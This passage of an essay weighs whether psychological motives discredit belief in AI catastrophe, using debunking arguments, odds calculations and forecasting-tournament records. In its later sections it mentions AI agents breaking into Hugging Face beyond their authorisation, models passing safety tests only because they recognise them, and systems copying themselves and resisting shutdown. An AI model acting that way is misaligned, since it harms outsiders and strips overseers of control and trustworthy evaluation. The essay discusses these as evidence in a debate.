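2. That something does not track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The case against AI risk researchers usually attributes their belief to a need for an epic mission or a refuge from nihilism. It assumes that this need explains the belief, and that the need has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The second premise is easy to grant, since a young man's longing to matter would be just as strong if AI were harmless. The first is much harder to establish. Kahane points out that every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't discredit relativity. An irrelevant cause debunks a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that the evidence played no part.

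Critics of AI researchers have rarely tried to show that much. Their explanations mostly concern why someone picked up the book, joined the group or stayed in it. A person can also start believing something for a bad reason and find good reasons later. If a programmer joined a safety organisation at twenty for the excitement and has since spent ten years testing models, we need to know what keeps him convinced now. Kahane adds, however, that the later reasons may also come from the original wish, in which case the programmer has only rationalised his belief.

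Even a fully successful debunking of a belief shows only that people aren't justified in holding it, not that it is false, as Kahane stresses. This is less than critics tend to want. Debunking can also work against both sides at once. If vanity explains why some people believe AI is dangerous and greed explains why others doubt it, neither group is justified, and the actual danger is unchanged.

Kahane, writing about moral beliefs, thinks debunking is most powerful where reasons run out and people fall back on intuition. Arguments about AI also rely on intuition in places. Carlsmith, for example, gave a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. His arguments supported a figure somewhere in the middle, but didn't favor 40% over 25% or 60%. A wish could change such a number a lot without causing an error that anyone could find in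 the argument. Motives are therefore a better reason to distrust the size of someone's p(doom) than to distrust the arguments behind it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a milder influence than need. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction about language and Harvard philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. Many AI researchers could similarly trace some of their beliefs to the forum they read as teenagers.

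The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that Cohen need not worry if his reasons are good, and can count it as luck that his education led him to them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks this would let people ignore almost any influence on their beliefs. Someone who discovers that a hypnotist made him believe Portland is the capital of Maine should become less sure of it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital. In her view, learning about an irrelevant influence undermines a belief when, and only when, it is evidence that the believer has made an error. She admits that it can still be hard to tell whether learning about a particular influence gives one such evidence.

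According to Vavova's summary, White (2010) argues in *You just believe that because* that these discoveries are disturbing only because they come with something else disturbing, such as disagreement. If so, a researcher who realises that he would be calm about AI if he had joined a different laboratory has mainly learned something he already knew, that some clever people are calm about AI.

White also points out that the cause of a belief can be a good reason for it. He believes that his friend Tom has a son because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, and this memory both causes and justifies the belief. Many influences on AI researchers give them some evidence but also sway them regardless of the truth. When someone fears AI "because he works at Anthropic", his job has given him worried friends, who may sway him whether or not they are right. It has also let him see models misbehave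 up close, which is evidence.

Even Kaplan's science fiction may be somewhat relevant. Mounk mentions a suggestion that AI models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, might pick up from science fiction plots how an AI is expected to behave. If so, the stories that frightened people would also slightly increase the danger.

*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. It can still be a reason to re-examine it. This seems the right advice for researchers who notice that they enjoy seeing themselves as among the few people who can save the world.

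### How much a motive weakens testimony

Most people can't check the technical case for or against catastrophe, so they rely on what experts believe. An expert's motives do matter to these people, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose half of the experts who study a warning would believe it if it were true, and only 5% would if it were false. You ask one expert, chosen at random, and she believes it. Her belief is ten times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false (0.5 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds that the warning is true by ten. If you had given the warning a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds are now 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

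Now give the experts a need that by itself produces belief in 30% of them, whatever the evidence. The other 70% judge as before. The chance that an expert believes the warning becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if it is true, and

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 if it is false.

The expert's belief now multiplies the odds by only 0.65 ÷ 0.335, or about 1.9. Your 10% rises to about 18% instead of 53%.

So the critics are right that a motive can make testimony much less valuable. In this example, the testimony loses most of its weight even though the need affects fewer than a third of the experts. But it still raises the probability. If the need worked on 90% of the experts, the factor would be 1.05. If it worked on all of them, the factor would be exactly 1, and the testimony would leave you at your original 10%. To push the probability below that, a critic would need to show that experts are more likely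 to believe the warning when it is false, and a need that operates regardless of the facts can't make them so.

Several experts whose belief meets a psychological need can together provide more evidence than one disinterested expert. If four of them reached the belief independently, their agreement would multiply the odds that it is true by about 14. But people who share a need often also share friends and reading lists, so four of them may provide little more evidence than one.

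The discount also applies only to what the listener takes on trust. If the same expert lays out every step of an argument, her need may explain why she looked for it, and perhaps why she missed a mistake, so the argument is worth checking carefully. Once someone has checked it, her need no longer matters, just as the character of Lewis's man with the accounts no longer matters once somebody has added up the figures.

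Outsiders can check only some parts of the case for AI catastrophe. METR, an evaluation group outside OpenAI, has investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody can yet inspect the goals of a superintelligence. Anyone who accepts an estimate for that part of the argument because Yudkowsky or Hubinger gives it is relying on his judgement, and should ask what might be distorting it.

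### Motives on the other side

People also have motives for disbelief. An executive whose company is worth a trillion dollars doesn't want regulators to be alarmed. A scientist who has spent thirty years on neural networks doesn't want to believe that the work was a mistake, and almost everyone would rather believe that their children will grow up. The same arithmetic applies to these motives. If a motive by itself makes 30% of experts disbelieve the warning, and the rest judge as before, their opinions have the following effects.

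| What you learn | Chance if the warning is true | Chance if it is false | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with no motive believes it | 0.50 | 0.05 | × 10 |
| An expert with no motive rejects it | 0.50 | 0.95 | × 0.53 |
| An expert with a motive to believe it does so | 0.65 | 0.335 | × 1.9 |
| An expert with a motive to reject it does so | 0.65 | 0.965 | × 0.67 |
| An expert with a motive to reject it believes it | 0.35 | 0.035 | × 10 |

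A "no" from a disinterested expert nearly halves the odds, while a "no" from an expert who stands to gain from saying it lowers them by about a third. The most useful row is the last, where somebody believes a warning he had a motive to reject. His belief is then as strong evidence as a disinterested person's.

The philosophy paper *That is just what they want you to believe* (2018) defends the idea that people should be less confident of a belief if the economic elite wants them to hold it. This idea is hard to apply to the dispute over AI risk because the elite appears to want people to believe several different things. Ng thinks that large AI companies profit from fear, and Ball thinks that the industry has exploited a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us. Yet Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that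 opposes strict regulation of AI. He backed out of a second $25 million donation in the autumn of 2026, according to a New York Times story listed by Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates.

People should apply the discount to themselves as well as to their opponents. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can reasonably keep their own view in a disagreement by attributing biases to the other side. As the title suggests, he doesn't exempt the person doing the attributing. Sceptics who write off Hubinger because he is surrounded by worried friends should also consider how their own friends influence them, though the comparison may still favour the sceptics.

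People who fear AI also attack one another's motives. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced systems. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she calls Carlsmith a sellout for taking a job at Anthropic and describes one of its best-known researchers as egocentric and hubristic. Shapira, who supports her organisation, objected to her psychoanalysing people. The accusation against Carlsmith shows how flexible such explanations are. When he worked for a funder of AI safety, a critic could say that his job depended on finding AI dangerous. Elmore can now say that his job at a company that builds AI depends on finding it safe enough, although the six premises of his 2021 argument have not changed.

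Zvi, a blogger who is worried about AI, wrote in October 2026 that AI's defenders relied mainly on personal attacks against anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. Sankar's phrase "doomsday cult" fits this description. But Zvi also says the attacks are meant to polarise the public, which is itself a claim about motives.

### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known quarrel of this kind in 2026 was between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. In September, Alexander grew frustrated with some of Pinker's social media posts and challenged him to a public debate about AI, with $5,000 against $1,000 at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter in the magazine Quillette and called such debates a "spectator sport".

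IT之家's Chinese summary of the letter, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reports that he conceded he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. It also notes the irony that many of the people driving the race come from the group that has always warned about the danger. This is a fair observation about their conduct, but it doesn't show what they believe. They might never have meant the warnings, or they might mean them and expect someone worse to build the technology if they don't, which is how Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic.

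Alexander replied with a letter. He wrote that Pinker had denied making personal attacks and had described his main contribution as reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He joked that he had proposed a debate because California law forbade him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He wrote that he would really enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him squirm.

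Few people document their own bad motives as thoroughly as Alexander does, but his wish to humiliate Pinker has no bearing on which of them is right. He answers four of Pinker's arguments in his letter before turning to Pinker's honour, and a reader can judge those answers without considering his temper. Pinker had objected, for instance, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extended from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replies that size isn't a single quantity either, because one person may be tall and thin and another short and fat, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than both. Someone might answer that a ship exceeds a person in every dimension, whereas today's AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. Alexander accepts that today's AI is uneven in this way, but expects that to change as the systems improve.

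Pinker (2026) published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. Alexander had said he wanted to ask "Really? Really?" after each of Pinker's sentences. Pinker made the phrase the heading of his opening section and quoted beneath it a passage about an AI wiping out humanity with biological weapons, taken from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. He was inviting readers to find Alexander's words embarrassing, as Alexander had wanted to do with his. Unlike an attack on motives, this kind of ridicule is at least aimed at a claim, but it has a similar weakness, because a passage can sound absurd and still be true.

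Ng, whose letter about the psychology of doom supplied several of the critics' explanations, is more careful than many of the people who use them. He prefers to argue about policies because individual motives are hard to guess, though he adds in The Batch that knowing people's motives helps him sympathise with them and predict what they will do. That is a sensible use of motives. A regulator should study a company's incentives to judge whether it will keep its promises, but he can't learn from them whether its model is safe.

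### What researchers have measured

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute had 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI examine one another's reasoning over several weeks. One group was made up of experts who were concerned about AI, and the other was mostly sceptical forecasters with excellent records. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

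The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would change the participants' minds. One of the best candidates was an independent finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only one. They found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other. The disagreement seemed to come more from different long-term expectations and different general pictures of how the world changes.

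The sceptics were just as stubborn as the concerned group, so stubbornness is not a reason to suspect only the concerned group of emotional need. The two groups also came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. If the groups differed only in how strongly the idea of an apocalypse attracted them, we would not expect these answers to be so close. Still, the study had few participants, the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and nobody measured their motives.

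Ignorance is another possible explanation of the disagreement. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that they fell roughly into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to seek power. The experts who were least concerned tended to know least about such concepts.

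Defenders can use this to argue that many sceptics have never encountered the case for danger, rather than having rejected it. The survey can't establish that, because scepticism could itself be the reason they are unfamiliar with it. People who think astrology is nonsense don't usually learn its vocabulary. An expert may also know an idea without knowing what LessWrong calls it. The result does affect how much weight an expert's opinion deserves, since someone's scepticism isn't evidence against an argument they have never considered.

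Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 members of the public in the United States and Canada about the end of the world. Nearly a third of the Americans expected it to happen in their lifetime. People differed on how near they thought the end was, whether humans or God would cause it, whether it would be good or bad, and how much they could personally influence it. These differences were correlated with how they saw more ordinary dangers. For example, those who thought the end was near tended to judge global risks as more serious.

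This gives the critics some support, because it suggests that a person's general beliefs about how the world will end can influence their view of particular hazards. But the survey found an association, and people might equally come to expect the end because they think the hazards are serious. The finding also isn't specific to AI researchers. If tens of millions of Americans expect the world to end soon, that expectation alone explains very little about why a few thousand people work on AI safety.

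The claim that people believe in AI catastrophe as a refuge from death resembles a better-known scientific theory, terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death hold more strongly to the worldview that makes their life seem lasting. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked some American students to write about their own death. The students then read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it, and favoured the patriotic author more strongly than students who had not been thinking about death.

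Many Labs 4, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2022, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others designed their own version, but neither group found the effect. Defenders of the theory disputed how the team had applied its rules for excluding data. The failure to replicate one experiment doesn't prove that fear of death has no influence on belief. It does mean that a critic who says AI researchers are fleeing from mortality can't simply cite an established law of psychology.

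None of these studies tested the psychological explanation. No published study appears to have measured whether AI risk researchers have a stronger need for meaning than other people, or whether those with the strongest need give the highest p(doom). Psychologists could measure this with existing questionnaires, which score how much meaning a person finds in life and, separately, how hard he is searching for it. The main difficulty is that someone who works on what he thinks is the most important problem in the world will probably report a meaningful life, so the study would have to start before people encountered the arguments and follow them for years. It would also have to include engineers who are hopeful about AI, for comparison.

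Even a clear finding that people with the need believe the warning more often than others would confirm that the need has an effect, but it would not show whether the warning is true. In the worked example, the need raises the share of experts who believe the warning from 50% to 65% if it is true, and from 5% to 33.5% if it is false. Experts without the need would therefore be the most informative group, because their rate of belief depends more on whether the warning is true.

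### Selection and late converts

People who work on AI safety are a poor sample for this purpose, even if they have no unusual needs. Kahane mentions a similar problem in philosophy. Most philosophers accept a thought experiment that is supposed to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among professionals may partly reflect who stayed in the field.

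The effect can be very large. Suppose 1,000 people hear the warning from the earlier example, which convinces 500 of them if it is true and 50 if it is false. Suppose also that 80% of the people it convinces, but only 1% of the others, make the subject their career. If the warning is true, the field will have about 405 members, and 99% of them will believe it. If it is false, the field will have about 50 members, and 81% of them will still believe it. A visitor who picks a member at random and finds that he believes the warning should therefore multiply the odds that it is true by only about 1.2. This is so even though nobody in the field is vain or frightened, and all its members may have reasoned honestly.

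In this example, the size of the field is a better guide than the agreement among its members, but only if the visitor knows how many people heard the argument. In real life, the number of jobs in the field also depends on what donors will pay for.

The staff of AI companies are self-selected too. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence is monstrous is unlikely to apply, and an employee who comes to think so may leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain will be calmer on average than everyone who has looked at the same systems. This is a reason to be cautious about reassurance from them, just as the selection Carlsmith noticed among his friends is a reason to be cautious about alarm from safety researchers.

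Defenders therefore emphasise people who came to the worry late and from outside AI risk research. The most prominent are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both had worked on the technology for decades and had strong reasons to think well of it. They belong in the last row of the table, where belief gets full weight.

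Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk more freely about the dangers of AI. He had previously thought that machines cleverer than people were decades away. He says he changed his mind partly because of how digital models learn. Thousands of copies can share at once what each has learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly by talking. Others can examine this reason. Bengio has said that he knew the arguments for years but set them aside, partly because scientists like to feel good about their work. He has also said that thinking about his grandson's future made the arguments harder to set aside.

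A determined critic can find a psychological motive for Hinton's and Bengio's concern about AI too. An inventor is a more important figure if his invention might end the world. Bengio's love for his grandson has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, but it may have helped him reason better if, as he describes it, it made him look at arguments he had been avoiding. An outsider can't tell whether a feeling has distorted someone's judgement or corrected an earlier distortion. A critic could find a motive for Hinton almost as easily as for a twenty-year-old on LessWrong, which suggests that finding one is too easy to count for much against a belief.

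LeCun saw the same developments and thinks that fears of extinction are misguided. If we apply the invented rates from the example and treat the three men as independent, two believers and one doubter multiply the odds of the warning by about 53:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 53.

That is far too generous. Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who spoke out within months of each other, so the second change of mind adds less evidence than the first. LeCun also has a record in neural network research, so ignorance of the technology can't explain his dissent.

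Publicity also skews the evidence, because newspapers cover a famous scientist who announces that his life's work might kill everyone, but not one who reads the arguments and is not convinced. If 100 equally distinguished scientists had studied a false warning, the example's rates would lead about five of them to believe it, and the newspapers would interview all five. Two converts are therefore impressive if only a handful of their peers have looked closely at the case, but not if a hundred have, and nobody has counted how many have done so.

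## How the predictions of believers and sceptics have fared

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about nine in ten of her 90% predictions come true. If only six in ten do, she is overconfident, even if her reasons sounded good.

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction this way, because no one would be left to record a correct one, and a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be proved wrong before then. But people who disagree about extinction have also made predictions about the nearer future, especially about how fast AI would improve, and the outcomes of many of those are now known.

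### The tournament of 2022

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events, usually no more than two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons and disease. Until the end of October they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the Institute, gives these medians.

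| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but still far below the figures that made news in 2026. The median AI expert in the tournament gave 1.1% for a period of nearly three decades, while Hubinger gave "above 10%" for a single decade.

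The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' answers. In both groups, those who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, lower than the superforecasters' own median. This result seems to favour the sceptics, but it comes from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this task also came from predicting one another, and they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. Nobody yet knows whether people who are good at guessing others' opinions are also more likely to be right about the end of the century.

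The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gives the critics better support. It reports that people who strongly believed in the risk from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues say this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, and doing so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due soon.

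The first finding has a more charitable explanation. Someone who thinks that AI will become lethal only after it surpasses people has no reason to make unusual predictions about 2024. The second finding is harder to explain charitably, because a person who misjudges how many others share his fear has made an ordinary error about the present.

The experts were also an odd sample. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the paper as reporting that 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas.

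A third reader noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on the participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the two groups.

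### What the first results showed

By 2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

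| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the true outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. All four outcomes depended largely on whether language models would improve quickly, so together they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio much closer to what a single question would give than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give. The experts also did badly, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%.

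Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, when the median expert had predicted 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000. The typical participant in either group did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend.

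Participants' accuracy in predicting the next few years had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. This result matters most to the charge of overconfidence, because it means critics can't dismiss the participants who feared extinction as bad forecasters. It also gives no reason to trust those participants more than the others about 2100.

The superforecasters should probably raise their estimate of extinction somewhat because they underestimated AI, but their own answers suggest a limit to how far. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such a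 system would do.

### Later forecasts by experts

In June 2025 the Institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Even so, they have tended to underestimate AI progress.

Late in 2025 the panel predicted the best score that AI would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert said 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between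 them. The forecast was clearly wrong, but reaching the 2030 figure within a few weeks is therefore weaker evidence of rapid AI progress than it seems.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In April, the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time was about an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

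The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have since 2025. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that level of reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Although they expect faster progress, more of the superforecasters (70%) than of the experts (58%) think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be good overall.

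People who expect disaster have predicted near-term AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five tests of AI ability and fairly close on two others. On the fifth, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%.

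They were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. A critic would predict that they would overestimate public concern, since people who are preoccupied with a danger easily imagine that everyone else is about to notice it. But their underestimate of revenue doesn't fit the accusation that they believe the industry's hype.

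Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the organisation behind *AI 2027*, which has an interest in the result, but the questions had answers that anyone can check. People in the survey who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. A year of accurate forecasts therefore didn't settle when the machines would come, let alone what they would do.

AI's progress at forecasting has surprised some forecasters. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that makes AI forecasting systems, though the public rankings he cites also show such systems near the top. The Institute went further in its report on its own forecasting test, *AI models have likely reached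 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, the firm that manages the pool of superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so current models are being compared with how people performed two years ago. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it.

### Individual records

Yudkowsky's early predictions were poor. In 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected these predictions in 2022 to argue that people worried about AI defer to Yudkowsky too readily.

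His defenders answer that he was barely an adult, and that he soon gave up the plan behind the second prediction. This partly excuses him, but both times he reasoned from theory to a confident claim about a technology that didn't exist, and his 99.5% is based on the same kind of reasoning.

Yudkowsky did better on a more recent question. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to develop more gradually, discussed whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano and much closer than the superforecasters, though he too had thought it unlikely. This result should roughly double the odds we give his picture of AI progress relative to Christiano's.

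The sceptics' best-known failure was doubting that language models would keep improving. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 did badly on trivial problems, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander recalls that he argued larger models would stop making such mistakes and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker noted that the current systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

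Alexander was right about the models, but he makes Pinker's position sound slightly sillier than it was, because doubting that something will improve exponentially is different from saying it will stop improving. Alexander is also one of the two parties to the quarrel he describes. Still, they now agree on the main point. Pinker conceded in his September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, but not that they are likely to kill anyone.

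Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025 the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would play a substantial part in solving one of the seven by 2040. If mathematicians accept the proof, AI will have done so fourteen years before that date.

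Alexander has also declared victory too early. In June 2022 he bet that within three years an image generator could draw several complicated scenes correctly, such as a fox wearing lipstick. Three months later he announced that he had won, but he had to apologise because the pictures weren't good enough. He did win the bet in 2025.

Marcus's record is better than his most-cited mistakes suggest. Before GPT-4 came out, he correctly predicted that it would still invent facts and make baffling errors. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't. Brundage would need to be about 91% confident that AI will succeed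 for those terms to be fair to him.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker quoted against Alexander, appeared in April 2025 with many dated predictions. Early in 2026 its authors graded the ones for 2025. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their descriptions of how people would build and use AI were on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario expected two years after publication would take about three. This is a respectable result for a detailed story about an unusual year, but the scenario clearly expected too much too soon. The authors were grading their own work, although the result they reported was unflattering.

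Pinker observes that 2027 was the most likely year in AI 2027's forecast and was six weeks away when he wrote. A reader could think the forecast was that everyone would be dead by then, but in the passage he quotes, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030. He does mention that its authors' median dates were later than 2027, so they had never thought the title year more likely than not.

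According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, have since moved their estimated dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. People who respond to evidence should sometimes revise their estimates in both directions, as these two did. A critic may liken them to prophets rescheduling the apocalypse, but prophets whose date has passed usually only postpone it.

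### From capability to catastrophe

Believers have so far predicted more accurately than sceptics how quickly AI would become capable. That supports one premise of the argument for catastrophe. Carlsmith's version of the argument has six premises. If we treat it as certain that people can build highly capable AI and have strong incentives to do so, and leave his other figures unchanged, his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rises from about 5% to about 10%. The rest of the argument depends on whether such systems would seek power against their makers' wishes and whether people could stop them, and test scores in mathematics and programming don't directly measure either.

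The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, comes closer. It confirms the warning that capable systems may act beyond what their operators have authorised, and harm outsiders, without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that such systems could overpower humanity, or that they would try.

If the incident was a product defect, as Sankar maintains, the company can find the fault and fix it like any other manufacturer. This explanation fits what happened about as well as the believers' does, so the incident alone doesn't show which is right, but the two lead to different predictions. If Sankar is right, such incidents should become rarer and milder as companies learn from them, even as the systems grow more capable. If the believers are right, repairs will hold for a while and then fail in new ways, and the failures will be harder to detect because the systems will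 be better at hiding them.

Over the next few years, the believers' case would also weaken if developers could reliably predict how a new model would misbehave, correct that behaviour, and find that the correction still held in a much stronger successor. It would strengthen if models that had passed every safety test turned out to have behaved well only because they recognised the tests, or if independent evaluators found a system that could copy itself and resist being shut down.

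The claims of sceptics who doubt the technology itself are easier to test. Their case would be stronger if the length of task that AI can manage levelled off for several years, or if Marcus won his bet comfortably. One of the tournament's questions is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so both groups will have been badly wrong again if he does, but we will learn very little if he doesn't.

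In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030. A win for Caplan would be only weak evidence against most believers. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade puts the chance of survival at 90%, and a sceptic puts it at nearly 100%. Surviving the decade would therefore lower the odds that the first person is right by only about a tenth. It would lower them by a factor of 20 for someone who had put the chance of extinction in that decade at 95%. Soares's "above 95 percent" has no date and applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, so it can be shown to be wrong only if someone builds one and humanity survives.

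## When a small probability of a vast outcome should decide what to do

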